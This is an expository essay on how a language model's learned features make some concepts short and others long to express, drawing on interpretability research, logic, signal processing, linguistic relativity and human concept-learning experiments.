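# How a Model's Representations Make Some Concepts Easy to Express and Others Hard

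## What it means for a concept to be easy or hard to express

A concept is a way of grouping cases that a system can use in more than one task. People have concepts, and on most accounts so do the neural networks behind chatbots and search engines, though not necessarily the same ones. Both kinds of system build their other concepts from a limited set of basic elements, called primitives. The things and properties that a system represents directly make up its ontology. A concept is easy to express when a single primitive covers it, and harder when the system has to build it from several.

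Human languages also make some concepts easier to express than others. The linguist Roman Jakobson, in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), gives examples from Chukchee, a language of northeast Siberia that had only recently acquired a written literature. Its writers used a phrase meaning "rotating nail" for "screw" and one meaning "hammering heart" for "watch". Both phrases convey the meaning, but they are longer than a single word would be. A language model's primitives are harder to see, and finding them takes some knowledge of how the model works.

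### From text to vectors

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every token's vector, partly using information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" is different after a passage about rivers than after a passage about loans. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

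The vectors a model computes as it processes its input are its representations of that input. You can picture each vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) used two models that produce such vectors for whole texts, one with 3,072 dimensions and the other with 4,096.

No single number in the list need mean anything by itself. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space. Peng and colleagues write it as a sum:

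$$f(x) = z_1(x)a_1 + z_2(x)a_2 + \cdots + z_M(x)a_M$$

Here $x$ is the input text and $f(x)$ is the model's vector for it. Each $a_i$ is a direction, a vector that is the same for every text. Each $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, a number that measures how strongly the feature is present in the text and is zero when the feature is absent. $M$ is the number of features. Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". One should be able to recover from its vector that the text is about tennis, that it mentions both players, that the event took place in England and that the victory was decisive. The activations for those features are above zero, while the activations for absent features, such as cats or algebraic geometry, are zero. Nearly all the activations are zero for any one text, a property called sparsity.

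The hypothesis has considerable support. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces this support back to early work on word vectors, where addition and subtraction tracked relations of meaning. Later work found directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal that researchers can detect and adjust to change a model's output. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical support as overwhelming. That seems a little strong, since researchers have mostly tested concepts they already thought to look for. Other work has found curved or many-dimensional structure in representations, though Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features that tend to occur together could produce it.

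### Features in a crowded space

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. A model might learn to represent furriness as one direction, and a text about kittens would then lie further along it than a text about spoons. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define a feature's value by the text alone, so a feature can exist even if no model represents it. Researchers also use "feature" for the units of the tool they use to search for such properties, and how closely those units match the properties is an open question.

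A dictionary is a set of feature directions whose weighted sums reproduce a model's representations. Peng and colleagues compare the directions to words and each text to a situation to be described with them. They characterise a dictionary by its size, $M$, and by the largest number of features that any single input needs, $K$. $M$ can be very large while $K$ stays small, much as English has a large vocabulary but most sentences use only a few words of it.

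Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions. If feature directions had to be perpendicular, a 4,096-dimensional space could hold only 4,096 of them. If they can overlap slightly, the number of available directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains. However, the overlap causes interference between features. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1, and their features have activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, measuring the vector along the first direction gives $z_1 + 0.1z_2$ instead of $z_1$. Interference from one other active feature does little harm, but interference from a thousand would swamp the signal, so superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. With more features than dimensions, many different lists of activations could also add up to the same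 vector. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, guarantee a unique answer if few of the activations are above zero and the directions are sufficiently well spread.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such a dictionary. Its first layer, the encoder, turns the model's vector into a much longer list of activations, and sets any that come out negative to zero. Its second layer, the decoder, multiplies each activation by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. If $\hat{z}_i$ are the activations, $\hat{f}(x)$ is the rebuilt vector and every direction has length one, training minimises the average of

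$$\|f(x)-\hat{f}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \hat{z}_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from few features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of these networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals. Because the remaining variance is unexplained, a concept that seems to be missing from the dictionary may still be in the vector.

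### Three costs that come apart

Calling a concept "hard" for a model can mean several things. One is that it has a long description length, which is the number of primitives or bits a system needs to state the concept. If the primitives are features, a concept with its own direction has length one. The same concept can have different lengths under different dictionaries of primitives.

Readout difficulty is how much data and computation a simple classifier, called a probe, needs to extract the concept from the representation. Researchers train the probe on the model's vectors for texts to which the concept does and does not apply. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish what a vector represents from what a linear readout can access, which is a reason to measure readout difficulty separately. Even a concept with its own direction can be hard to read out. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation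 Space of Language Models* points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting texts may pick up other things that occur alongside the concept. For example, if every text about fraud in the sample is also about banks, the probe may learn to detect banks instead of fraud.

One measure of how hard a concept is to express is the number of words or tokens needed to convey it in a given vocabulary. In *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) ask the reader to imagine English without the word "house". Speakers could still describe a house each time they mentioned one, but the description would be cumbersome and wouldn't fit into compounds like "houseboat" and "courthouse". As a real example, they cite the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which they need a dozen English words to explain.

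New York City shows how the three can change independently. In a hypothetical example, Templeton and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with no feature for the city could still specify it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state" (assuming Buffalo doesn't count as large). New York City would then have a description length of two. If a larger sparse autoencoder trained on the same model found a dedicated New York City feature, the description length would drop to one. Larger dictionaries do gain narrower features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

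But the language model hasn't changed, so a probe for New York City trained directly on its vectors needs just as much data as before. English hasn't changed either, so naming the city still takes three words, or one abbreviation.

Readout can also be difficult in ways that a count of features doesn't capture. The obvious probe for the small dictionary adds the two activations and fires when the total is high. On a sentence comparing Chicago with Albany, both features could be active even though the text never mentions New York City. Excluding such cases might take more examples or a more complicated classifier, though the description length would still be two. A dictionary is also not always the best tool for finding a concept. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* notes growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear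 methods.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that a system can express every concept but needs longer descriptions for some than for others. The strong claim is that the system cannot express some concepts, however long the description.

Evidence for the weak claim would be a way to express each concept that seemed out of reach, however clumsy, and a measurable sign of difficulty, such as a longer description or a probe that needs more examples. A failed search isn't enough to support the strong claim, since a longer description might have succeeded. For a model's representations, there is at least a clear test in principle: if a concept applies to one input and not to another, and the model has exactly the same vector for both, then no readout from that vector can tell them apart. Exact matches are probably rare. More realistically, the vectors differ so slightly that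 noise hides the difference, and then the strong claim is hard to distinguish from the claim that the concept is very hard to express.

Linguists have argued for decades over a similar question, whether all natural languages can express the same things. The philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed that every proposition is the sense of some sentence in every natural language, and, more modestly, that whatever can be expressed in one language can be expressed in any other. Von Fintel and Matthewson (2008), in *Universals in semantics*, review attempts to refute the modest version. A single untranslatable proposition would refute it, but a missing word is not enough. The linguist Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no word for "most", and that a speaker who wanted to say "we ate most of the fish" used two clauses, one about the bigness that was eaten and one about the smallness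 that was not. Those two clauses may still express the same proposition. Von Fintel and Matthewson repeatedly find that what can be said simply in one language can also be said in another, though with some added complexity.

The better candidates for the strong claim involve subtler parts of meaning. Burushaski, a language of Pakistan, has one word for a sibling of the same sex as the speaker and another for a sibling of the opposite sex. A storyteller can therefore mention a same-sex sibling repeatedly without revealing whether the two are men or women. English "brother" reveals the sex, and "sibling" is odd enough to alert the reader. This example fits Jakobson's view that languages differ essentially in what they must convey rather than in what they may convey. Swear words are also hard to translate, because no neutral paraphrase seems to carry their force. Von Fintel and Matthewson conclude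 that the strongest form of translatability fails. They find it reasonable to hold that core truth conditions can be translated, but admit that they don't know how to state that position precisely.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precursor of these claims is linguistic relativity, the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. It is usually named after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, although the anthropologist Harry Hoijer coined the label "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis" only in 1954, after both had died. Whorf wrote that we "dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages", by which he meant grammar more than vocabulary. Sapir is a poor representative of the strong version, in which language determines thought, because he also held that any language is equipped for whatever its speakers want to communicate.

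The strong form of linguistic relativity holds that language determines thought, so speakers of some languages would be unable to think certain thoughts. Few researchers now accept this. The weak form holds only that language influences thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* (2024) explains that critics call this banal unless someone turns it into a testable hypothesis. Some of the tests have used colour. Greek has separate words for light and dark blue and none for blue in general, and in one experiment Greek speakers were quicker to categorise chips of the two shades, though English speakers can also see the difference. The effect is real but small, and *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (2026) describes the wider debate as ongoing.

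Number words give a sharper test, because exact quantities past three or four are hard to take in at a glance. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Pirahã has only three quantity words, roughly "one", "two" and "many", and an early study concluded that its speakers did not represent exact quantities above three. Later experiments cast doubt on that, because Pirahã speakers succeeded on several exact matching tasks and had trouble when the sets were larger or they had to rely on memory. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (2022) interprets these results as showing that number words were helpful but not required. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, people who could count only to about 20 did fairly well on simple matching, but on harder tasks they seemed to switch to estimating for quantities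 above the highest number they could count to.

Da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested twelve speakers of Awetý, a language with exactly twenty number words, and found that they did about as well as twelve Portuguese speakers on non-verbal tasks. The sample is small, and the exact-number tasks stopped at twenty, so the result does not show how Awetý speakers handle numbers they have no words for. On the whole, the number studies support the weak claim, and the disadvantage of lacking number words grows steeply as the task gets harder, though the effects of language are difficult to separate from those of schooling and culture.

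A second precursor is the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor did most to develop. It holds that people think in an internal code, separate from any public language, with its own primitives, or basic symbols, and its own rules for combining them. If so, the lack of an English word for a concept is weak evidence about whether English speakers can think it. Any limits on what they can think would come from their stock of basic symbols, and Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new one.

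Researchers can't open a person's head and list those symbols, but they can record every internal vector of a language model and look for a dictionary that fits, so an old philosophical question is now partly experimental. Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that humans and machines share some concepts but each have some the other lacks. They allow that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, which is the weak claim, but they argue for inventing new words because those descriptions may be long.

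## Why the same concept is short in one set of primitives and long in another

How much a new word shortens a description depends on which primitives were already available. Logic and signal processing have exact results on this, and the easiest to check by hand concerns parity.

### Parity

Suppose a system has ten yes-or-no inputs, and a concept applies when an odd number of them are "yes". This concept is the parity of the inputs. Suppose also that the system can write rules only in one flat form, as a list of terms joined by "or", where each term joins inputs or their negations by "and". With three inputs, and a bar for "not", the rule is

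$$a\bar b\bar c \;\lor\; \bar a b\bar c \;\lor\; \bar a\bar b c \;\lor\; abc$$

Every term must include every input. If a term left one out, flipping that input would change the parity but not whether the term holds, so the term would accept a combination with an even count. Each term therefore matches exactly one combination of inputs. Half of the $2^n$ combinations have an odd count, so the rule needs $2^{n-1}$ terms. For ten inputs, that is 512 terms of ten inputs each, or 5,120 mentions of inputs in total.

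If we add the primitive "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, the parity of $n$ inputs can be written as a chain of $n-1$ exclusive-ors. For ten inputs, the chain has nine operators, and each input appears once.

Most of that gap comes from the flat form. If the system can nest "and", "or" and "not" freely, it can write "x exclusive-or y" as "x and not y, or y and not x", which mentions each side twice. Splitting the ten inputs into two groups of five, and then splitting each group until single inputs remain, gives a rule with 112 mentions. All three languages can express the same rules, but this one takes 5,120 mentions in the flat form, 112 with nesting, and 10 with exclusive-or as a primitive.

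Other concepts get longer with exclusive-or. Consider formulas without negation that use exclusive-or to join terms, where each term is either a single input or an "and" of several inputs. In such a formula, "a or b" becomes "a exclusive-or b exclusive-or (a and b)". "At least one of ten inputs" takes 1,023 terms, but it can be written with nine ordinary "or"s.

### Spikes and waves

The dictionaries used on language models add up directions instead of combining inputs by logic, but sums have a similar trade-off. Take a signal of $N$ numbers, such as the air pressure at a microphone at $N$ moments. We can write it as a sum of spikes, each nonzero at a single moment, or as a sum of $N$ waves of different frequencies, called the Fourier basis. A single spike is one term in the spike basis but needs all $N$ waves in the Fourier basis, because every wave contributes to it equally. Likewise, writing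 a single wave as a sum of spikes takes all $N$ of them.

In 1989 David Donoho and Philip Stark showed that something like this holds for every signal. If a nonzero signal needs $N_t$ spikes or $N_f$ waves, then $N_t N_f \ge N$. *Discrete uncertainty principles and sparse signal processing* points out that a sum is sometimes more telling than a product, and here the product rule implies that $N_t + N_f \ge 2\sqrt{N}$. Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, gave an elementary proof that covers any two orthonormal bases, meaning sets of perpendicular directions of length one. Let $\mu$ be the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between a direction in one basis and a direction in the other. If a signal needs $A$ elements of one and $B$ of the other, then

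$$A + B \ge \frac{2}{\mu}$$

For spikes and waves, $\mu = 1/\sqrt{N}$. With $N = 1024$, this is 1/32, so the two counts must multiply to at least 1,024 and add up to at least 64. A single spike needs all 1,024 waves, for a sum of 1,025. A comb of 32 equal spikes, spaced 32 moments apart, needs only 32 waves and so reaches the minimum of 64. Such combs are very unusual, and changing the heights of the spikes at random almost always produces a signal that needs all 1,024 waves. When $N$ is prime, no comb fits and the sum must exceed $N$, so the two counts for any signal of 1,021 points must add up to at least 1,022.

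The parity result shows only that some concepts are long in a given language. The uncertainty principle is stronger, because it rules out any signal that is very short in both bases. However, the strength of this limit depends on how different the bases are. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the two counts need only add up to 4, and if the bases share a direction, the minimum is 2, which every nonzero signal meets. Two dictionaries for the same language model could therefore both describe most texts briefly if they shared most of their features.

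Pooling the two bases also gives a single dictionary of 2,048 elements. A signal made of one spike and one wave can then be described with two elements, while either basis alone would need about a thousand. The same inequality also limits how many short descriptions a signal can have in the pooled dictionary.

### Grue, bleen and the ugly duckling

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a well-known argument in 1955 that logical form cannot identify which primitives, if any, are simpler than others in themselves. If some are, a concept's real length may be its length in those. His argument uses two invented color words. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. An object is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before then, or if it is green and nobody does.

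Something is "grue" if it is examined before 2050 and green, or not examined before 2050 and blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colors. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two claims differ about emeralds that nobody examines until after 2050. The two clauses and the date in the definition of "grue" don't show that it is more contrived than "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need both to define "green", as "examined before 2050 and grue, or not examined before 2050 and bleen".

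Grue is a form of parity. If every object is either green or blue, an object is grue when "it is green" and "someone examines it before 2050" are both true or both false, which is the opposite of exclusive-or. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman describe a version of the grue problem in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). With only "and", "or" and "not", "red or square, but not both" takes more operators than "red or square". If exclusive-or is also a primitive, each takes one operator. They conclude that neither concept is more complex in any independent, objective sense.

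Any reason to prefer green must therefore come from outside logical form. Nelson Goodman based the preference on which words people have used successfully in past predictions. Another possible reason is that human eyes respond to wavelength and not to the date.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe reached a similar conclusion about what makes two things alike. His "ugly duckling" theorem assumes that two things are alike to the extent that they belong to the same classes. If any set of objects counts as a class, every pair of objects shares the same number of classes, so all pairs are equally alike. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats this result and grue as examples of one kind of relativity, which arises from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

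Two ducklings (A and B), a cygnet (C) and a swan (D) can form $2^4 = 16$ possible classes, including the empty one. Four classes contain both ducklings: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Four also contain both duckling A and the cygnet: {A, C}, {A, B, C}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}. In general, any two of $n$ objects share $2^{n-2}$ classes, because each of the other $n-2$ objects can be in or out. By this count, a duckling is as similar to a cygnet as it is to another duckling.

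Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls the conclusion "barely believable" and looks for a premise to reject. One option is to deny that every class corresponds to a real property, for instance by excluding properties built with "not" and "or". Blumson argues that this often fails. He says that on David Armstrong's version, no object would have more than one property, and no two different objects would resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties but weight them by how natural or important they are.

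Weighting some classes more than others solves the problem for the four birds. Suppose {A, B} and {C, D} each have a weight of 10 and every other class has a weight of 1. The two ducklings then share classes with a total weight of 13, as do the cygnet and the swan, while a duckling and the cygnet share classes with a total weight of only 4. This unequal weighting is the bias needed to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The logic of classes alone cannot provide it, but a set of primitives can if classes with shorter descriptions get more weight.

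A language model's features bias which texts it represents as similar. If feature directions were perpendicular and of length one, the dot product of two texts' vectors would equal the product of each feature's activations in the two texts, summed over all features. Any other properties the texts shared would add nothing to this measure of similarity, because only features that have their own direction and are active in both texts contribute to it.

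### How much a change of language can cost

There is a limit to this relativity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K_U(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ in a programming language $U$. If the language is universal, meaning that it can run any computation, then the invariance theorem applies. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

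$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

Because $U$ is universal, someone can write an interpreter for $V$ in it, a program that reads any $V$ program and runs it. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest $V$ program for $x$ gives a $U$ program for $x$ that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on $x$.

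If the shortest program for an object has a billion bits, an interpreter of ten thousand bits makes almost no difference to the total length. But most concepts that people care about are short. Suppose $c$ is 1,000 bits, and that concept A takes 20 bits in $U$ while concept B takes 60. The theorem allows the lengths in $V$ to be 60 and 20, or 900 and 5. The order of A and B is certain to stay the same only if their lengths in $U$ differ by more than $2c$, here 2,000 bits. Green and grue differ by only a few symbols, far less than the constant, which is why Piantadosi and colleagues write that Kolmogorov complexity comes only "close to resolving" the grue problem.

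The theorem applies only to universal languages, and flat rules are not one, so it is consistent with parity, where the gap between the flat form and exclusive-or doubles with every extra input. Flat rules have no loops and no way to define a term once and reuse it. In a programming language, parity is a loop that flips a bit for each "yes", and the same few lines work for ten inputs or ten thousand. The theorem doesn't cover sums of spikes or waves either, because they aren't universal.

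A dictionary of features can only add directions together, so it isn't a universal language, and the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that two dictionaries will assign similar lengths to the same concept. By contrast, a language model that writes text can define a term in one sentence and use it in the next.

Some cognitive scientists think of concepts as programs, partly because programs can define terms and reuse them. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) surveys this work. Once a programmer has written an addition function, other programs can call it by name without repeating its contents, much as a person who has grasped addition doesn't rebuild it from counting each time. Programs can also generate examples of a concept. Parab describes a model by Lake and colleagues (2015) that represents a handwritten character as a program for drawing it, built from parts,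 sub-parts and their spatial relations. The model learned new characters from one example with human-level accuracy on a set of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems.

Noah Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum note in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* that cognitive scientists had built many kinds of model, some of which could not express each other. For example, grammars could not be written as graphical models (networks of variables that depend on one another), and graphical models could not be written as grammars. Programs that include random choices offer a common language for all of these models. However, someone still has to choose the programs' starting primitives, and Parab leaves that question open.

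### What people find hard to learn

If people prefer rules that are short in their own mental language, then which concepts they find hard is evidence about their primitives. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared concepts defined on three yes-or-no features that include four of the eight possible objects. These concepts fall into six types if we treat concepts as the same when they differ only by swapping or reversing features. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and type VI hardest.

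Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, explained the order by the length of the shortest formula that defines each type using "and", "or" and "not". He measured length by counting every mention of a feature and called the total Boolean complexity.

| Type | A rule of this type, for features a, b and c | Feldman's length | Length after further simplification |
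|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is absent | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 |
| III | if c is present, b is absent; if c is absent, a is absent | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at most one of the three is present | 6 | 5 |
| V | a is present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 |
| VI | an even number of the three are present | 10 | 10 |

Formula length predicts the order of difficulty well but not exactly. Feldman reported an exact match, but he used shortcuts to find his formulas, because finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, and two of the six can be shortened. Type III, for instance, reduces to "neither a nor c, or c without b", which has four mentions. That ties it with type II, although people found type III harder.

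The match is much worse with exclusive-or as a primitive. Type VI is three-input parity, so it would take three mentions, while type III would still take four. People should then have found type VI easier than type III, but they found type VI the hardest of all.

Feldman also ran a much larger experiment, with 41 types of concept in six families and 215 people in total. Participants saw drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each concept, a screen showed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into examples and non-examples of a new species. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say whether each belonged to the species. Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. People also did consistently better when the species was the smaller of the two groups, even though a concept and its negation have the same complexity. Together,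 the two factors explained about half of the variance in performance.

In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the experiment, Chater (2000) called the result important within the restricted domain of Boolean concepts and asked how far it might generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002) went beyond Boolean concepts in *Categorization Under Complexity*, testing regular and irregular categories in two dimensions. They found that description length again accounted well for performance.

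Feldman assumed that the primitives were "and", "or" and "not". Piantadosi and colleagues tried to infer them from people's answers in a learning experiment. They recruited 1,596 people online to learn the meaning of "wudsy", a word from an alien language. Each person saw 25 sets of one to five coloured shapes, said which shapes in each set were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. The experiment used 108 meanings for the word, from "circle" to "exactly one other element is the same color". For each candidate set of primitives, the researchers built a learning model biased toward short rules, fitted it to people's answers on one sequence of sets, and tested it on another.

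For concepts that need only Boolean logic, the best model had "and", "or", "not", "implies" and "if and only if" as primitives, and explained 88 percent of the variance in people's answers. A model whose only connective was "not both", which can express all the same rules, explained 84 percent and did significantly worse in a statistical comparison. A model with the best set of primitives but no preference for short rules explained 77 percent. The data could not reliably separate the best model from the one with just "and", "or" and "not". People may have "if and only if" as a primitive but use it reluctantly, which would fit their trouble with parity, since "if and only if" is the negation of exclusive-or.

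Other meanings needed quantifiers (terms such as "there exists" and "for all"). Here the evidence also bears on the strong claim, because a Boolean language without quantifiers provably cannot express a concept like "tallest", however long the formula. In the experiment, the Boolean model could not represent "there is another object with the same colour", yet people learned it fairly quickly. The best model in this part had "there exists", "for all" and "there is at most one", and explained about 66 percent of the variance. Adding quantifiers over properties instead of objects (as in "there is some colour that they all have") made every model worse. Piantadosi and colleagues say that they tested what is natural to learn, not what people are able to think. People can understand "not both", for example, when someone explains it.

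### Why simple meanings recur across languages

If some meanings are easier for people than others, we might expect languages to have words for the easier ones. In 2008, von Fintel and Matthewson judged that the study of semantic universals, the features of meaning that all languages share, was too immature for researchers to investigate where they come from. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) argue in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* that this has changed, because there is now more comparative fieldwork and researchers can test explanations with computational models.

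Their main example is words like "every", "many" and "few". If many nurses work long shifts, then many nurses work shifts, so a true sentence with "many" stays true when its second part becomes more general. A true sentence with "few" stays true when that part becomes more specific, so if few nurses work shifts, then few nurses work long shifts. A word that always behaves in one of these two ways is monotone. In 1981 Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that in every language, all simple words of this kind are monotone or combine monotone meanings with "and", as "exactly three" combines "at least three" with "at most three".

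"An even number of", another form of parity, fails the test because adding one more nurse can make the sentence true or false. English speakers need several words to express it, and if Barwise and Cooper are right, no language has a simple word for it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik score its monotonicity at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik consider two explanations for why languages have words for some meanings and not others. One is that languages tend to have words for meanings that are easy to learn. The other is that languages balance the complexity of a vocabulary against how precisely it lets people communicate. These explanations can lead to different predictions, since a meaning that is slow to learn may still be worth a word if people need it often. They also discuss a possible counterexample to the learning explanation, a property called conservativity.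 "Every" is conservative because the truth of "Every nurse smokes" depends only on the nurses and which of them smoke. Some people have argued that "only" is not conservative, while others reply that it isn't the relevant kind of word.

### Whether description length and learnability are the same

Description length and learnability are related, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose a learner knows that the right rule takes $\ell$ bits to write down, so there are at most $2^\ell$ candidates, and picks any candidate that fits every example so far. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases survives $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Multiplying by the number of candidates bounds the chance that any such rule survives, and that chance is at most $\delta$ once

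$$m \ge \frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

To be 95 percent sure that a rule's error rate is at most 10 percent, 169 examples are enough if the rule is 20 bits long, and 308 are enough if it is 40 bits long. A learner therefore needs fewer examples when it measures length in a language where the right rule is short.

The calculation ignores the work of finding a rule that fits, which for parity can vary greatly even when the rule's length stays the same. If the ten inputs are random and a learner knows nine of them, the chance that the total is odd is still exactly one half, so no smaller set of inputs gives any hint of the answer. A learner that builds on clues from individual inputs will therefore make no progress. This is one reason neural networks, which are biased towards simple features, can have difficulty learning parity. A learner that already knows the concept is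 the parity of some of the inputs can treat each example as an equation and solve for which inputs matter, and ten suitably varied examples are enough. If some labels are wrong and there are many more inputs, nobody knows an efficient method.

In experiments with people, concepts of the same length also differed in difficulty. People learned "circle and blue" more easily than "circle or blue", though each takes two features and one connective. They also found "blue or green" easier than "circle or blue", perhaps because it involves only one dimension. Feldman's two factors left half of the variance unexplained, and one of them was unrelated to length.

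It is also somewhat circular to infer people's primitives from learning data and then use description length in those primitives to explain learning. Piantadosi and colleagues reduce the problem by testing each model on sequences of examples that they had not used to fit it, but they did not test it on new concepts. For a given learner, description length predicts learnability well, but a concept can have a short description and still be very hard to learn.

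## How training decides which concepts a model represents directly

A language model learns its features during training, when an algorithm called gradient descent makes many small changes to the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce its prediction errors. Nobody gives the algorithm a list of concepts to represent. A concept tends to get its own direction if having one reduces the errors enough. Whether it does depends on how often the concept comes up in the training text, how hard it is to compute, and what else the vector has to hold.

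### Sharing dimensions

An example with two features and a single dimension shows when superposition reduces a model's error. Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and each is present in a fraction $p$ of texts, independently of the other. If the model used the dimension for the first feature and ignored the second, it would be wrong about the second whenever that feature was present, for an average squared error of $p$. The model could instead use the dimension for both features, with positive values indicating the first and negative values indicating the second. This works unless both are present, when they cancel and the model misses both. That happens in $p^2$ of texts and adds a squared error of 2 each time, so the average error is $2p^2$. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. If each feature is present in 1 percent of texts, the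 average error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 when one feature is ignored, which is fifty times as large.

If one feature is common and the other rare, with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, sharing adds $2p_1p_2$ to the loss, while ignoring the rare feature adds $p_2$. So sharing is better only if the common feature is present in fewer than half of texts. Representing the rare feature can reduce the loss by at most $p_2$, so the rarer a feature is, the weaker the training pressure to represent it.

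Researchers study larger versions of this problem by training toy networks on artificial features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) follows a 2022 set-up by Elhage and colleagues that sets every input below a threshold between 0 and 1 to zero. At a threshold of 0.9, each feature is active 10 percent of the time. Changing the threshold controls how much superposition the network learns.

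*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that $m$ features can share a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ if at most $k$ of them are active at once, and that no arrangement can do much better. The theorem assumes the linear representation hypothesis and activations between −1 and 1. It also requires each feature to have a linear readout, which is a fixed direction whose dot product with the vector gives the feature's activation to within an error $\varepsilon$, for every possible combination of $k$ active features.

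To prove that this many dimensions is enough, the paper picks the directions at random. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so with enough dimensions every pair has a dot product smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. Even if all $k$ active features interfere in the same direction, they then shift a reading by less than $\varepsilon$. With the constants from the proof, a suitable set of directions exists if

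$$d \ge \frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. An error below 0.5 is small enough to tell a present feature from an absent one. For 4,096 dimensions, the formula then allows about 9 million features if at most four are active at once, but only about 28,000 if five are. If ten are active it allows just 13, so the guarantee is worthless there, because 4,096 perpendicular directions would do far better.

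Those figures are for the worst case. When feature directions are random, some interference is positive and some negative, so most of it cancels. With 20 features active at full strength in 4,096 dimensions, the reading for an absent feature is typically off by about 0.07. With 300 active, it is typically off by about 0.27, and around 3 percent of absent features would read as more than half present, which is about 30,000 false positives if there are a million features.

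Compressed sensing shows that a non-linear readout can work with a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$, so doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the requirement, instead of roughly quadrupling it as with a linear readout. But a neural network layer can't run such a method in one step, and adding an offset and the usual kind of activation function to the linear readout doesn't lower the requirement much. The vector can therefore contain a feature that the next layer can't read.

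The theorem shows only that good arrangements exist, and gradient descent might not find them. The next layer also has a limited number of neurons, each of which can read only one direction, and the paper leaves open how several layers together make use of so many features. Still, the formula suggests that lack of room rarely stops a rare concept from having its own direction. The requirement depends mainly on how many features are active at the same time. Going from one million features to two million raises it by about 5 percent, because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm.

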